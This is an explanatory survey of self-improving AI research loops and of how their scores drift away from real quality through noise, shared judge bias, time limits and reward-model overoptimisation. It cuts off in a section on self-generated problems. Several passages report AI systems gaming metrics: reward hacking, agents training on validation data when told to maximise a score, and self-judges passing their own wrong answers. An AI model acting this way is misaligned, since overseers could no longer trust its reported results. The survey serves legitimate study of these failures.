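# Self-improving loops in AI research and the decay of their quality signals

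## What a self-improving research loop is and what its quality signal does

A research loop is a repeated cycle in which an AI system proposes a change, tests it, and keeps or drops it. Researchers call the loop self-improving when it changes an AI system, and recursively self-improving when the changes also make that system better at producing further improvements. These loops now tune the code that trains language models, rewrite the software around those models, and generate their training data. They all need a score or verdict to pick the better version. Whether they improve the judgement behind AI research, or only its pace, depends largely on how well that score tracks real quality and whether it continues to do so as the loop runs.

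### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, publicly released a small research loop called *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026). In it, an AI agent (a language model that can run code and act on the results) tries to improve the training of a small language model on a single graphics processor. The loop has three main files. The first is the training program, which contains the model's architecture and learning procedure, and the agent may rewrite any of it. The second prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not change it. The third contains plain-text instructions, which the human edits.

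In each trial, the agent edits the training program, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and measures validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. If the number falls, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it in the next trial; otherwise it reverts the edit. The loop runs about 12 trials an hour, or 100 in a night. Karpathy fixed the training time so that a change to the model's size can be compared fairly with a change to, say, its batch size. He notes that the loop therefore finds the best model for one machine in five minutes, so results from different machines cannot be compared.

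In one overnight run, the agent completed 126 experiments and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, VentureBeat reported. Karpathy then left an agent working for two days on a 12-layer model. It tried about 700 changes, 20 of which helped, according to Kahn (2026), *‘The Karpathy Loop’*.

Better evidence came when Karpathy moved those changes to a larger model. Autoresearch uses training code from his nanochat project, whose *Leaderboard* page tracks how long a machine with eight processors takes to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on CORE, a score that combines 22 evaluations. On 9 March 2026, changes found by a private version of autoresearch cut that time by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, on a 24-layer model. Karpathy launched the run with the same command as the previous record except for one setting, the amount of training data per parameter, which he lowered from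 9.5 to 8.7. So most of the reduction seems to have come from the model needing less training to reach the same quality.

CORE is a noisy score. Karpathy had run the previous record seven times with the same command, and the results ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677, with three of the seven below the GPT-2 threshold of 0.2565. The new version averaged 0.2690 over five runs, well above the threshold. But it only slightly improved on the previous record's validation loss, a less noisy measure (0.71808 against 0.71854), so Karpathy did not shorten the training further.

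As Kahn points out, this is self-improvement only in a loose sense, since the agent tunes a different and much smaller model rather than itself. Some critics also told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the automated search over model designs and settings that large laboratories have used for years. Karpathy answered that the older methods had nothing like a language model that writes arbitrary code, learns from its earlier experiments and can go online. He is right about what the agent can do, but *Leaderboard* does not compare it with a conventional search given the same budget, so we can't tell whether that ability produced the 11%. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, lists the nanochat speedups among the anecdotes about AI contributions to AI research, which seems appropriate for a single project.

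Karpathy claimed more broadly that an agent swarm can work on "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, soon reported a 19% performance gain on a company model after 37 experiments in one night. If the method is that general, its results depend mostly on the choice of metric.

### The parts of a loop

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) supplies terms that fit nearly any loop. The *improver* is the part that proposes changes. In autoresearch it is the agent with its page of instructions, and in other loops it is the system being changed. The *quality signal*, which the paper calls the "development signal", is the score or verdict used to decide which changes to keep. It can be bits per byte, a software test, a reference answer, the system's assessment of its own work, or the output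 of a *model judge*, an AI model or learned scorer that grades outputs. A rule then turns the signal into a decision. Autoresearch uses about the simplest rule possible: keep the edit if bits per byte went down.

An *audit* measures the loop's result and plays no part in the loop's choices. Its tasks must be *held out*, meaning they were never used to select a change, a checkpoint or a setting. Its grader must also not share the systematic errors of the judge that guided the loop. A benchmark of fresh tasks can therefore fail as an audit if the judge that guided the loop also grades the answers.

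Autoresearch has no built-in audit, because every decision is based on the same validation text. Karpathy's leaderboard run came close to an audit, with a larger model, a different score and five repeats. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) applies a similar loop to spacecraft control problems and includes a separate checking procedure that runs when the loop stops. The procedure measures how much the score varies with the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), reruns the winning configuration on fresh seeds, and requires its improvement to exceed that variation by a set margin. It also prunes the winner's individual edits. These checks guard well against luck but not against a fault in the metric, since the reruns are scored with the same metric.

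Loops also differ in what they change, and the differences matter for what a rising score can mean:

- **One answer.** A model criticises and revises its draft. The next task starts from the same system as before.
- **The model's weights.** The model trains on data or feedback that it generated, and the effect lasts.
- **The harness**, the code around a model that controls its search, memory and tools. In an example from Schmid, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an agent spent 17 hours and about $50 of compute editing the harness of the model Kimi K3, which then solved 79 of 89 command-line tasks instead of 69.
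- **The improver.** The system rewrites the procedure that proposes changes. Permission to do so does not make the new procedure better, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng warn.
- **The evaluator.** The loop alters its own definition of success, so scores from before and after the change no longer share a scale.

People disagree about which of these deserves the word "recursive". Chen, Zhu and Zheng require that a later improver produce better successors than an earlier one. Schmid also requires the system to make the test harder in later rounds, while still being unable to cheat it. An experimenter can check Chen, Zhu and Zheng's narrower definition with a *swap test*, which runs an earlier and a later improver from the same start on the same budget and audits what each produces. Checking Schmid's definition, however, requires an independent way to tell that the new test is better than the old.

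Most current work is more modest than either. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study "bounded self-refinement," its term for a system improving against a fixed evaluator outside its control.

### From proof to test

The idea is much older than the practice. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines. It could then build a successor better than itself, and that successor could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He took for granted that the designing machine could tell a better design from a worse one.

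Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, made that step explicit and demanded a proof. The Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine, a routine that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, the environment so far as the designers can specify it, and a utility function. In the typical case utility is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

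u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the machine's current state, Env the state of its environment, r(t) the reward at time t, and T the end of the machine's lifetime. The search routine produces candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs. The machine carries out a rewrite only after proving that making it now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code as it is includes continuing the search, so the proof also accounts for every alternative the machine might have found later. Schmidhuber can therefore call an accepted rewrite globally optimal, relative to the machine's axioms and resources. Autoresearch, by contrast, accepts each gain as it finds it, so it can reach a dead end.

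Requiring proof severely limits a Gödel machine, which must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time or memory. That would exclude almost every improvement of interest in modern neural networks, since nobody can prove from axioms that a new learning rate will yield a better language model. The proof also guarantees only an increase in u, so if the designers specified the wrong u, the machine will provably get better at something they did not want.

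Current systems still rewrite themselves but don't require a proof that each rewrite is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the self-modifying agents in the survey by Chen, Wang and Qu, takes its name from Schmidhuber's design but evaluates its rewrites by how well the new agent does on coding tasks. This makes practical loops possible, but it means a rewrite is accepted because it tested well, not because it was proved to be better. A proof stays valid however many candidates the search tried, while a good test score becomes weaker evidence as the loop tries more candidates, because some will score well for reasons unrelated to quality.

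The loop also has no other measure of quality. It discards real improvements that don't raise the score and keeps changes that raise it for bad reasons, which later changes then build on. Chen, Wang and Qu therefore include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement. They rank evaluators from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided assessment of itself at the bottom, and observe that systems with higher-ranked evaluators have demonstrated stronger self-improvement.

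*Signal decay* is the loss of agreement between a quality signal and real quality as the loop runs or as the systems under test change. It is closely related to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The most blatant form is *reward hacking*, in which a system raises the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), on a research loop for four-legged robots, notes that a loop with a single score can do this in familiar ways, by changing the random seed or narrowing the data that the score covers. Signals can also decay without such tricks, through luck, shared errors or a test that has become too easy.

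Autoresearch's quality signal could mislead because a five-minute trial favours models that learn fast at the start. An edit that speeds up the first minutes of training but does harm over several hours would pass. This evidently did not affect the March edits much, since they carried over to a larger model and a run of nearly two hours. Their success is evidence that the signal was reliable at that stage of the search, but weaker evidence that it will remain so over the next 700 edits, after the agent has used up the easy gains.

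### Speed, products and judgement

Discussions of these loops often confuse three claims. The first is that research has become faster, with more experiments run or more changes accepted per day. The second is that the final model or program beats the initial one in an audit. The third is that the improver has developed better *research judgement*, which people in the field often call taste, meaning it has become more skilled at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results.

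A research loop can speed up even when its agent's judgement gets worse. Karpathy's two-day run tried about 700 changes and kept 20, a success rate of just under 3%. If a laboratory repeated the run with ten times the hardware and a cheaper agent, only 1% of whose ideas helped, it would try 7,000 changes in two days and keep 70. If the changes were of similar size, research would move three and a half times as fast, though the agent's ideas helped only about a third as often. Anyone who watched only the leaderboard would see the acceleration and might well credit it to a cleverer agent.

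Success rates alone can't show whether a system has become better at finding improvements, because the easy gains are found first. A strong agent that starts from a well-tuned program may find fewer improvements than a mediocre one that starts from a poor program, which is why a swap test gives agents a common starting point. In the Kimi K3 example, the edited harness solved ten more tasks, but Schmid notes that this result doesn't show whether the updated system had become better at finding its next change.

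Six days before the autoresearch record, Karpathy switched nanochat to a different training dataset, and the time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02. This was the largest single drop in *Leaderboard* up to that point and more than three times what the agent then saved. Karpathy had tried other datasets many times without success, and a contributor suggested the one that worked. An agent in the public version of autoresearch could not have made that change, because the data is in the file it may not edit. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* deliberately imposes the same limit, letting only a human introduce a new kind of setting. A loop can therefore perform very well within limits that someone else chooses, and choosing them is a large part of research judgement. These cases don't prove that people have better judgement than the agents, because the agents never had the chance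 to choose.

Schmid writes that "taste is not a metric". Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish checking whether a research direction has succeeded from choosing what to evaluate in the first place. They treat the first as a verification problem, which better evaluators should help with. The choice comes earlier, and their ranking of evaluators does not address it. The robot project in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* tries to bring that choice inside the loop, which consults a separate component for all subjective judgements at four fixed decision points. The verdicts of such a component are another quality signal, and like any other they can stop tracking quality.

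## Theory: why scores can rise when quality does not

Any score that a loop acts on mixes a candidate's real quality with some error. Chen, Zhu and Zheng write this as

r(c) = u(c) + e(c)

where c is a candidate, r(c) the score that the loop sees, u(c) the candidate's true expected performance and e(c) the error. A loop that keeps the candidates with the highest r collects high values of u and high values of e alike. How far this misleads it depends on where the error comes from, and the simplest source is chance.

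### Selection from noise

Suppose the loop scores the initial system and N proposals on one development set, and every proposal is exactly as good as the initial system. The errors in the scores are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, with standard deviation σ. The loop accepts a proposal whenever it outscores the current best.

The i-th proposal wins only if its error is the largest of the i + 1 errors drawn so far, which has probability 1/(i + 1). The expected number of accepted proposals is therefore

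1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

For 99 proposals this comes to about 4.2. If the errors are normally distributed, the average reported gain is σ times the expected maximum of N + 1 standard normal draws, or 2.51σ for 99 proposals. If σ is 2 points, the loop reports an average gain of about 5 points from changes that did nothing. A pass/fail test of 625 tasks has about that much noise when a system passes half of them. In an audit with fresh tasks and an unbiased grader, the average gain would be zero.

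The false gain depends on the total number of candidates the loop scores, however it divides them into rounds, and it grows slowly. With 1,000 useless candidates, it would be about 6.5 points instead of 5. For the roughly 700 changes in Karpathy's two-day run, the formula predicts about 6 acceptances by luck, and he kept 20. Luck probably doesn't explain most of them, though the comparison is loose. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call their result a reference point rather than a bound because candidates scored on the same tasks share part of their error. If useless candidates shared all of it, the loop would accept none of them.

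The effect appears in practice. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that in Athanor, an automated system for post-training research, a winning candidate's first score exceeded the average of its later scores in 19 of 23 cases. They suggest estimating the false gain directly by running the same loop with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help.

### Reusing a test set safely

Using new test tasks for every decision would remove most of the problem, but few projects have the resources to create them. In 2015 Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, which adds enough noise to results from a test set that no result depends much on any one item. The same year, Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder, a leaderboard that releases a new score only when an entry clearly beats the previous best. Both limit how much information about the test set reaches whoever designs the next candidate.

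Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply the idea to self-improving loops with a promotion rule called REUSE. They identify three sources of false promotions. The best of several candidates in a round is often the luckiest, each round adds another chance of a mistake, and later candidates adapt to earlier results on the same tasks. Standard corrections for multiple comparisons handle the first two but not the third, because they assume that nobody used the test set to design the candidates.

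REUSE tells the agent only which candidate it promoted, if any, and never a score. The agent can still learn from these decisions. But once a sequence of past decisions is given, the next candidates no longer depend on the test set, so an ordinary statistical test is valid for them. REUSE therefore divides one error allowance α among the comparisons that could arise under every possible sequence. In round t, after p promotions and with K candidates a round, each comparison gets

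δ = α · w · v / [C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1)], with w = 1/[t(t+1)] and v = 1/[(p+1)(p+2)]

Here C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to place p promotions among the earlier rounds. The rule compares a candidate with the current system task by task and ignores ties. It then computes the probability that fair coin flips would give the candidate at least as many wins on the remaining tasks as it actually got. The candidate passes if that probability is below a set fraction of δ. With probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is a real improvement on the population from which the test tasks came.

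The rule pays for this guarantee by missing small gains. The smallest true gain it can reliably detect is roughly

√(2d · ln(2/δ) / n)

where n is the number of test tasks and d the share of tasks on which the two systems differ. Take α = 5%, eight candidates a round, 2,000 tasks and d = 10%. In the first round the rule needs a true gain of about 2.7 points. By round 100, after three promotions, δ has shrunk to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ and the rule needs 6 points. A test set of 10,000 tasks would bring that back down to 2.7. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a class of threshold rules, comparable growth is unavoidable.

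They tested REUSE on a loop in which a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, revised a program that classifies forest cover. Each run lasted 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals a round, and each rule got 30 runs. A separate set of 50,000 examples, which no rule could use, showed which promotions were false. With a test set of 2,000 examples, the results were:

| Promotion rule | False promotions, all runs | True final gain (points) | Overstatement of the gain (points) |
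|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the round | 75 of about 390 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Elite (population-based search) | 89 of about 429 | 6.72 | 0.47 |
| Equal split of the error allowance | 0 of about 39 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 0 of about 96 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

The naive rule in the first row ended with as good a classifier as REUSE. About a fifth of its promotions were false, but they evidently did little damage, and its test score overstated a gain of 7 points by less than half a point. A laboratory that wanted only the classifier would lose almost nothing by using the naive rule, but one that measured research progress by counting promotions would overcount by about a quarter.

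The rule in the third row ignores adaptation to the test set and still made no false promotions, so these runs don't show that adaptation did much harm. This weakens part of the argument for REUSE. REUSE beat that rule by finding more of the real improvements, probably because it uses more of its error allowance in the early rounds, when large gains are easiest to find.

### Bias that the audit shares

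The guarantee of REUSE applies to performance as the grader scores it. If the grader is biased, a larger test set only measures the biased score more precisely. Chen, Zhu and Zheng split the error of the loop's judge into noise and a systematic bias b(c), such as a preference for long or plausible answers. The audit's grader has an error of λ · b(c) plus noise of its own. The coefficient λ is 0 if its errors are unrelated to the judge's bias, and 1 if it is the same judge used in the same way. Provided the audit's own noise averages out to zero,

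expected audited gain − expected true gain = λ × expected growth of b

Suppose a loop improves an agent's research proposals using a model judge that overrates long ones. At the start, the judge overrates the agent's proposals by 3 points. After twenty accepted changes, the proposals are much longer and the judge overrates them by 13 points. Their true quality has risen by 2 points. Ignoring noise, the loop reports a gain of 12 points, and an audit with λ = 0.6 reports 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 8. Three-quarters of the audited gain is bias, but someone who saw both figures would probably conclude that the loop had exaggerated a solid gain.

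Bias in the scores does harm when it grows, since a constant bias would cancel out when one score is subtracted from another. Selection tends to make it grow. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) defines a run's proxy-quality gap as the absolute difference between the evaluator's score and the true quality of the run's output. The more runs a search ranks, the more likely it is that the evaluator overrates the winner, an effect Akhbari calls the "overfitting tax". Spreading the same number of runs over more generations does not necessarily reduce this effect.

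To estimate λ, an auditor needs a reference grader whose errors are unrelated to the bias. This can be a program that checks the property in question, a panel of experts with measured agreement, or a fixed set of labelled answers. A judge from a different model family may not be enough. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a self-play experiment by Zhou in which judges from other families accepted many of the same wrong answers. They also cite MASS, a system by Lee and colleagues that uses one model as agent, evaluator and optimiser. Its scores from model judges rose while its results on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat. Shared bias is a bigger obstacle to measuring research judgement than to measuring programming, because research proposals often lack the suitable reference that code and mathematics usually supply.

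### A changing criterion

When a loop revises its own judge, scores can rise simply because the new judge is more lenient. Suppose the first judge gives the initial system 60 points, and by round five a revised judge, 8 points more lenient, gives the current system 66. The first judge would have given the current system 58, so the system has got 2 points worse even though its reported score rose by 6. Conversely, if a system makes its own test harder in later rounds, as Schmid requires of recursive self-improvement, its score can stay flat or fall even as the system improves.

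Scoring both systems with both judges would expose the shift, but it wouldn't show which judge is right. For that a loop needs something fixed outside itself. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, by Iacob and colleagues, checks each replacement evaluator against such a reference before adopting it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that this makes the evaluators comparable with one another, but not the outputs that they grade. (A similar confusion prevents a single run from showing that the improver has got better, since the improver and the system it works on change together.)

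Chen, Wang and Qu divide the field by whether a loop has a fixed external evaluator. They say that loops with one converge, while loops that also rewrite their own criteria can diverge. They concede that their classification of the literature does not record whether a loop's criterion is still the right one.

### Drift under a bounded test

Even a fixed test with no noise or bias can mislead if it stops too early. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) model agents as programs and ask whether an automatic gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else. No gate that always returns an answer can do this if candidates may run for any length of time. The proof constructs a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Adding randomness to the gate or hiding its code doesn't help, because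 such a candidate exists whether or not anyone can find it.

A time limit removes this obstacle. The gate can run each of a finite list of candidates up to the limit and pick one that scores higher than the current agent. A candidate that tried to run the whole gate inside itself would exceed the limit and score zero. But the gate's guarantee then applies only to the time-limited score, and Moser and colleagues show how that score can differ from the true one.

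Take 2k tasks and an initial program that solves all of them, each just after the time limit. Every update makes one task fast and breaks another. With k = 3:

| Accepted updates | Solved in time (bounded score) | Solved late | Failed | Solved at all (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In general, k updates raise the bounded score from 0 to k but halve the true score from 2k to k. The gate scores a late answer as zero, the same as a wrong one, so the loss never appears in its score. The construction does not depend on luck, a biased judge or an attempt to cheat.

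This existence proof shows that a loop can follow such a path, but not how often one would. Each update has to do two specific things at once, and most changes to a real system probably don't. Still, autoresearch's five-minute trials carry the risk of the same trade.

Moser and colleagues advise keeping the limit low in each round, for speed, and occasionally re-evaluating with a higher one. Any limit longer than the delay reveals the loss. In their construction, re-evaluating after every ten updates would reveal the drop after at most ten tasks had been lost. Karpathy in effect did one such re-evaluation when he transferred his agent's edits to a run of nearly two hours. It is an open question how fast the drift can grow if the improver adapts to the re-evaluation schedule.

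### Over-optimising a learned reward

The best-known measurements of signal decay come from reward models, which are trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to score new ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a fixed "gold" reward model, whose score they treated as true quality and could measure whenever they needed to. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's choices, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked both scores. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

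For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's distribution of answers has moved from the original. The curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, say, the peak comes at a divergence of 7.4 and a gain of 1.36, and by a divergence of 55 the entire gain is gone. A loop that watched only the proxy would have no reason to stop in between.

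Larger language models gained less from the optimisation, but they over-optimised by about the same amount. A penalty on divergence, a common safeguard, did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Over-optimisation evidently doesn't require an explicit reward model to exploit. They used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score, so their measure of true quality was itself a model judge.

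Neither study settled how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit. In their model each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. A system that learns from M comparisons and stays within a divergence of K can gain at most

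σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. More optimisation helps only until K reaches roughly the logarithm of the data. Beyond that point the system has used up what the comparisons revealed about true quality. More data raises the ceiling very slowly. Since the ceiling grows with the square root of a logarithm, doubling it means raising the number of comparisons to about the fourth power, from 600 to some 130 billion.

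In this model the achievable gain levels off, while in the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton the gain fell. These results are compatible because the bound describes the best possible use of the data. A proxy that always equalled the expected true reward given the comparisons could be optimised without loss, but trained reward models are not guaranteed to match that expectation.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the best achievable gold score depends on the amount of data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The best gold score each proxy could reach closely followed √(log M), with R² between 0.947 and 0.992. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. They selected among sampled answers instead of training a new model,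 and the gold standard was again a model rather than people.

A learned judge holds a limited amount of information about quality, and running a research loop for longer doesn't add any. So at some point the money is better spent on new judgements from outside the loop.

### What the idealised models leave out

These results assume independent errors, additive biases or normally distributed rewards, and real loops only roughly satisfy these assumptions. The null loop also assumes that no proposal is any good. When many proposals are good, real differences between candidates outweigh the noise, and choosing the highest score mostly selects for quality.

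Evidence from human research is reassuring on this point. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy dropped on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over to them. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle and found little substantial overfitting.

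Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found the same with AI agents. Agents built on Claude Opus worked on eight datasets, from census records to language modelling, for up to several hundred iterations each. Validation scores and hidden holdout scores moved together throughout. Bertran and colleagues then had a model compress each winning strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens and gave the prompt to a fresh agent that had the training data but no access to the validation set. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original's performance, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. A prompt that short can hold very little information about the quirks of a validation set, so the strategies can hardly have depended on those quirks.

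Agents that received only one bit of feedback per attempt (whether it beat the previous best) did as well as agents that saw full scores. This suggests that the secrecy that REUSE depends on may do little to hurt a loop's performance.

This restraint came from how the agents normally search, and it disappeared when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score at all costs. The validation result was then more than 10% better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 checkpoints, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples.

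The benign results are also partly due to large validation sets. Those for classification had at least 5,000 examples, which keeps the noise in accuracy below about 0.7 points, so even 99 useless proposals would add less than 2 points to the score. Many agent benchmarks are far smaller. The test in the Kimi K3 example had 89 command-line tasks, and its noise could reach 4 points at the starting pass rate.

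More importantly, all these studies compare two sets of examples scored by the same metric. This comparison can reveal that a loop has overfitted to one set, but it can't reveal a fault in the metric, which affects both sets equally. For example, a judge that overrates long proposals will also overrate them in the holdout set, and a time limit that excludes slow successes will exclude them from both sets.

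## Experiments in which models learn from their own verdicts

A model that grades its own answers never runs out of feedback. Human labeling is slow and expensive, and people can't reliably grade work beyond their expertise. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang et al., 2024) also argues that human preferences may limit the model to human-level performance, and that a separate, frozen reward model can't improve along with the model it trains.

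### How a model trains on its own grades

In the method of Yuan and colleagues, the model writes several answers to a prompt and then scores each of them by following a grading prompt. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair. A training method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) then raises the probability of the preferred answer y⁺ relative to the rejected answer y⁻ by minimising

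−log s( β · [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] )

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, π₀(y) is that probability before training, β is a constant and s is the logistic function. The formula does not depend on whether y⁺ is correct. If both answers are wrong, training favours the kind of wrong answer that the judge grades higher. The updated model then writes and grades the answers for the next round.

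After three rounds of training on its own verdicts, a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters outranked Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) gave the model a third role, judging its own gradings, so that training covers judging as well as answering. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 22.9% to 39.4%. The judge tended to favour long answers, which can make answers longer each round, so the method selects the shorter answer when two scores are close. AlpacaEval's grader is also a language model, so we can't tell from either result how much of the gain a person would recognise.

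When answers are short enough to compare, a model can judge them by vote instead of scoring them. It answers the same question many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and trains towards it. In other loops, the model also writes the questions. *Absolute Zero* (2025) does this with programming tasks, because running the code shows whether an answer is right. This loop needs no labelled data, but the verdicts come from running the code, so the model isn't learning from its own verdicts in the same sense.

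### When self-grading can teach anything

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p, and its judge accepts a share a of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones. Among the accepted answers, the share that is correct is

p·a / [p·a + (1 − p)·f]

Suppose a fraction p of a model's answers are correct, and the model accepts a fraction a of its correct answers and a fraction f of its incorrect ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct exceeds p only if a is greater than f. If p is 20%, a is 90% and f is 30%, then 43% of the accepted answers are correct, and training on them should help. If f rises to 85%, the share falls to 21%, barely above the original 20%. So the model has to be better at recognising a correct answer than at producing one. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap.

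Code and mathematics often have such a gap. Chen, Wang and Qu conclude from their survey that self-training works where answers can be checked and degrades elsewhere. They also cite an influential study which found that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse.

Voting instead requires that the model's errors not all favor the same wrong answer. On a question with one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, if the model is right 60% of the time on each independent attempt, the majority of nine attempts is right 73% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 27% of the time, and training on the vote entrenches the mistake. When wrong answers are spread over many values, however, the correct answer can win the vote even if the model gives it in only a minority of attempts.

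Open-ended work makes both conditions harder to meet. *Semantic Voting* (2025) notes that models judging themselves favor their own output, and that self-judging presumes a model that already evaluates well. *S3Gym* (2026) compared agents' scores for their own actions with the environment's rewards and found only partial agreement. In chess, agreement was near random and over-confidence was highest. Self-judging was less reliable when rewards depended on hidden dynamics or an opponent's strategy than when an action had an immediately visible result. Even accurate self-judging was not enough for improvement, because agents still had to turn the feedback into reusable rules and strategies. Research is more like chess, since the value of an experiment often becomes clear only much later.

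### Errors that become more convincing

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tracked a model's verdicts and its true accuracy as it trained on those verdicts. In each round, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered 128 grade-school maths questions four times each. It judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and Zhou used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou then measured its accuracy on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions with an exact-match check not used in training. The experiment ran for two rounds with each of three random seeds.

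The judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while true accuracy fell from 0.209 to 0.202. When Zhou extended the training to five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy stayed flat.

The judge's initial error rates explain much of this. It accepted 96% of correct answers but also 65% of wrong ones. At those rates, about 72% of the accepted answers were wrong, and so were 97% of the rejected ones. Most training pairs would therefore have consisted of a wrong answer the judge accepted and a wrong answer it rejected.

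Many of the new errors also passed judges that had no part in the training. For one of the three seeds, the judges accepted these shares of the model's wrong answers:

| Judge | Before self-training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

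Judges from the three model families all accepted 581 of the wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors were independent. This shared bias makes a second model judge a poor check on the first. Using unanimous acceptance as the training reward did not help either. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and a larger Qwen judge that was not used in the reward also accepted more wrong answers.

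Accuracy was low by design, because the model had to answer in a fixed format with its reasoning switched off. The excess of the pass rate over accuracy equals (1 − p)·f − p·(1 − a), where p is accuracy and f and a are the shares of wrong and right answers that the judge passes. The excess therefore cannot be larger than the error rate, 1 − p. When the model could reason step by step and got 76% to 88% of answers right, the excess was only 0.09 to 0.13. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers on which the model started at 89%, the pass rate was slightly below accuracy. A research system working on problems it usually gets wrong is thus more exposed to this failure than a model that gets most answers right, which is fairly safe from it.

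In a control run, Zhou replaced the judge with the exact-match check. The gap between the pass rate and accuracy then barely changed instead of growing, so the judge's reward evidently caused the inflation. But accuracy rose by only 3 points even with perfect labels, so the model had little to learn in this set-up. Its flat accuracy when trained on the judge's reward is therefore weaker evidence against self-grading than the judge's rising pass rate.

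The best remedy was to make the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the candidate. On a subset of 128 questions, this cut the rate at which it accepted wrong answers to 1%, whereas telling it to recompute the answer left the rate at 72%. The judge could solve 93% of these problems. On programming problems, the same remedy helped a judge with 8 billion parameters but harmed one with 1.7 billion, which got most of its own solutions wrong. A related reward, based on a solution the judge wrote without seeing the candidate's, kept false acceptances near zero during training, but true accuracy didn't rise.

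The decay doesn't always occur. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, the pass rate inflated in only three of five runs. The decay can also occur without training. On programming problems, picking the judge's favourite of 16 solutions raised the excess from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

### Problems the model sets for itself

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, had a model generate both the questions and the labels. Their loop starts with two copies of one base model, a challenger and a solver, and repeats these steps:

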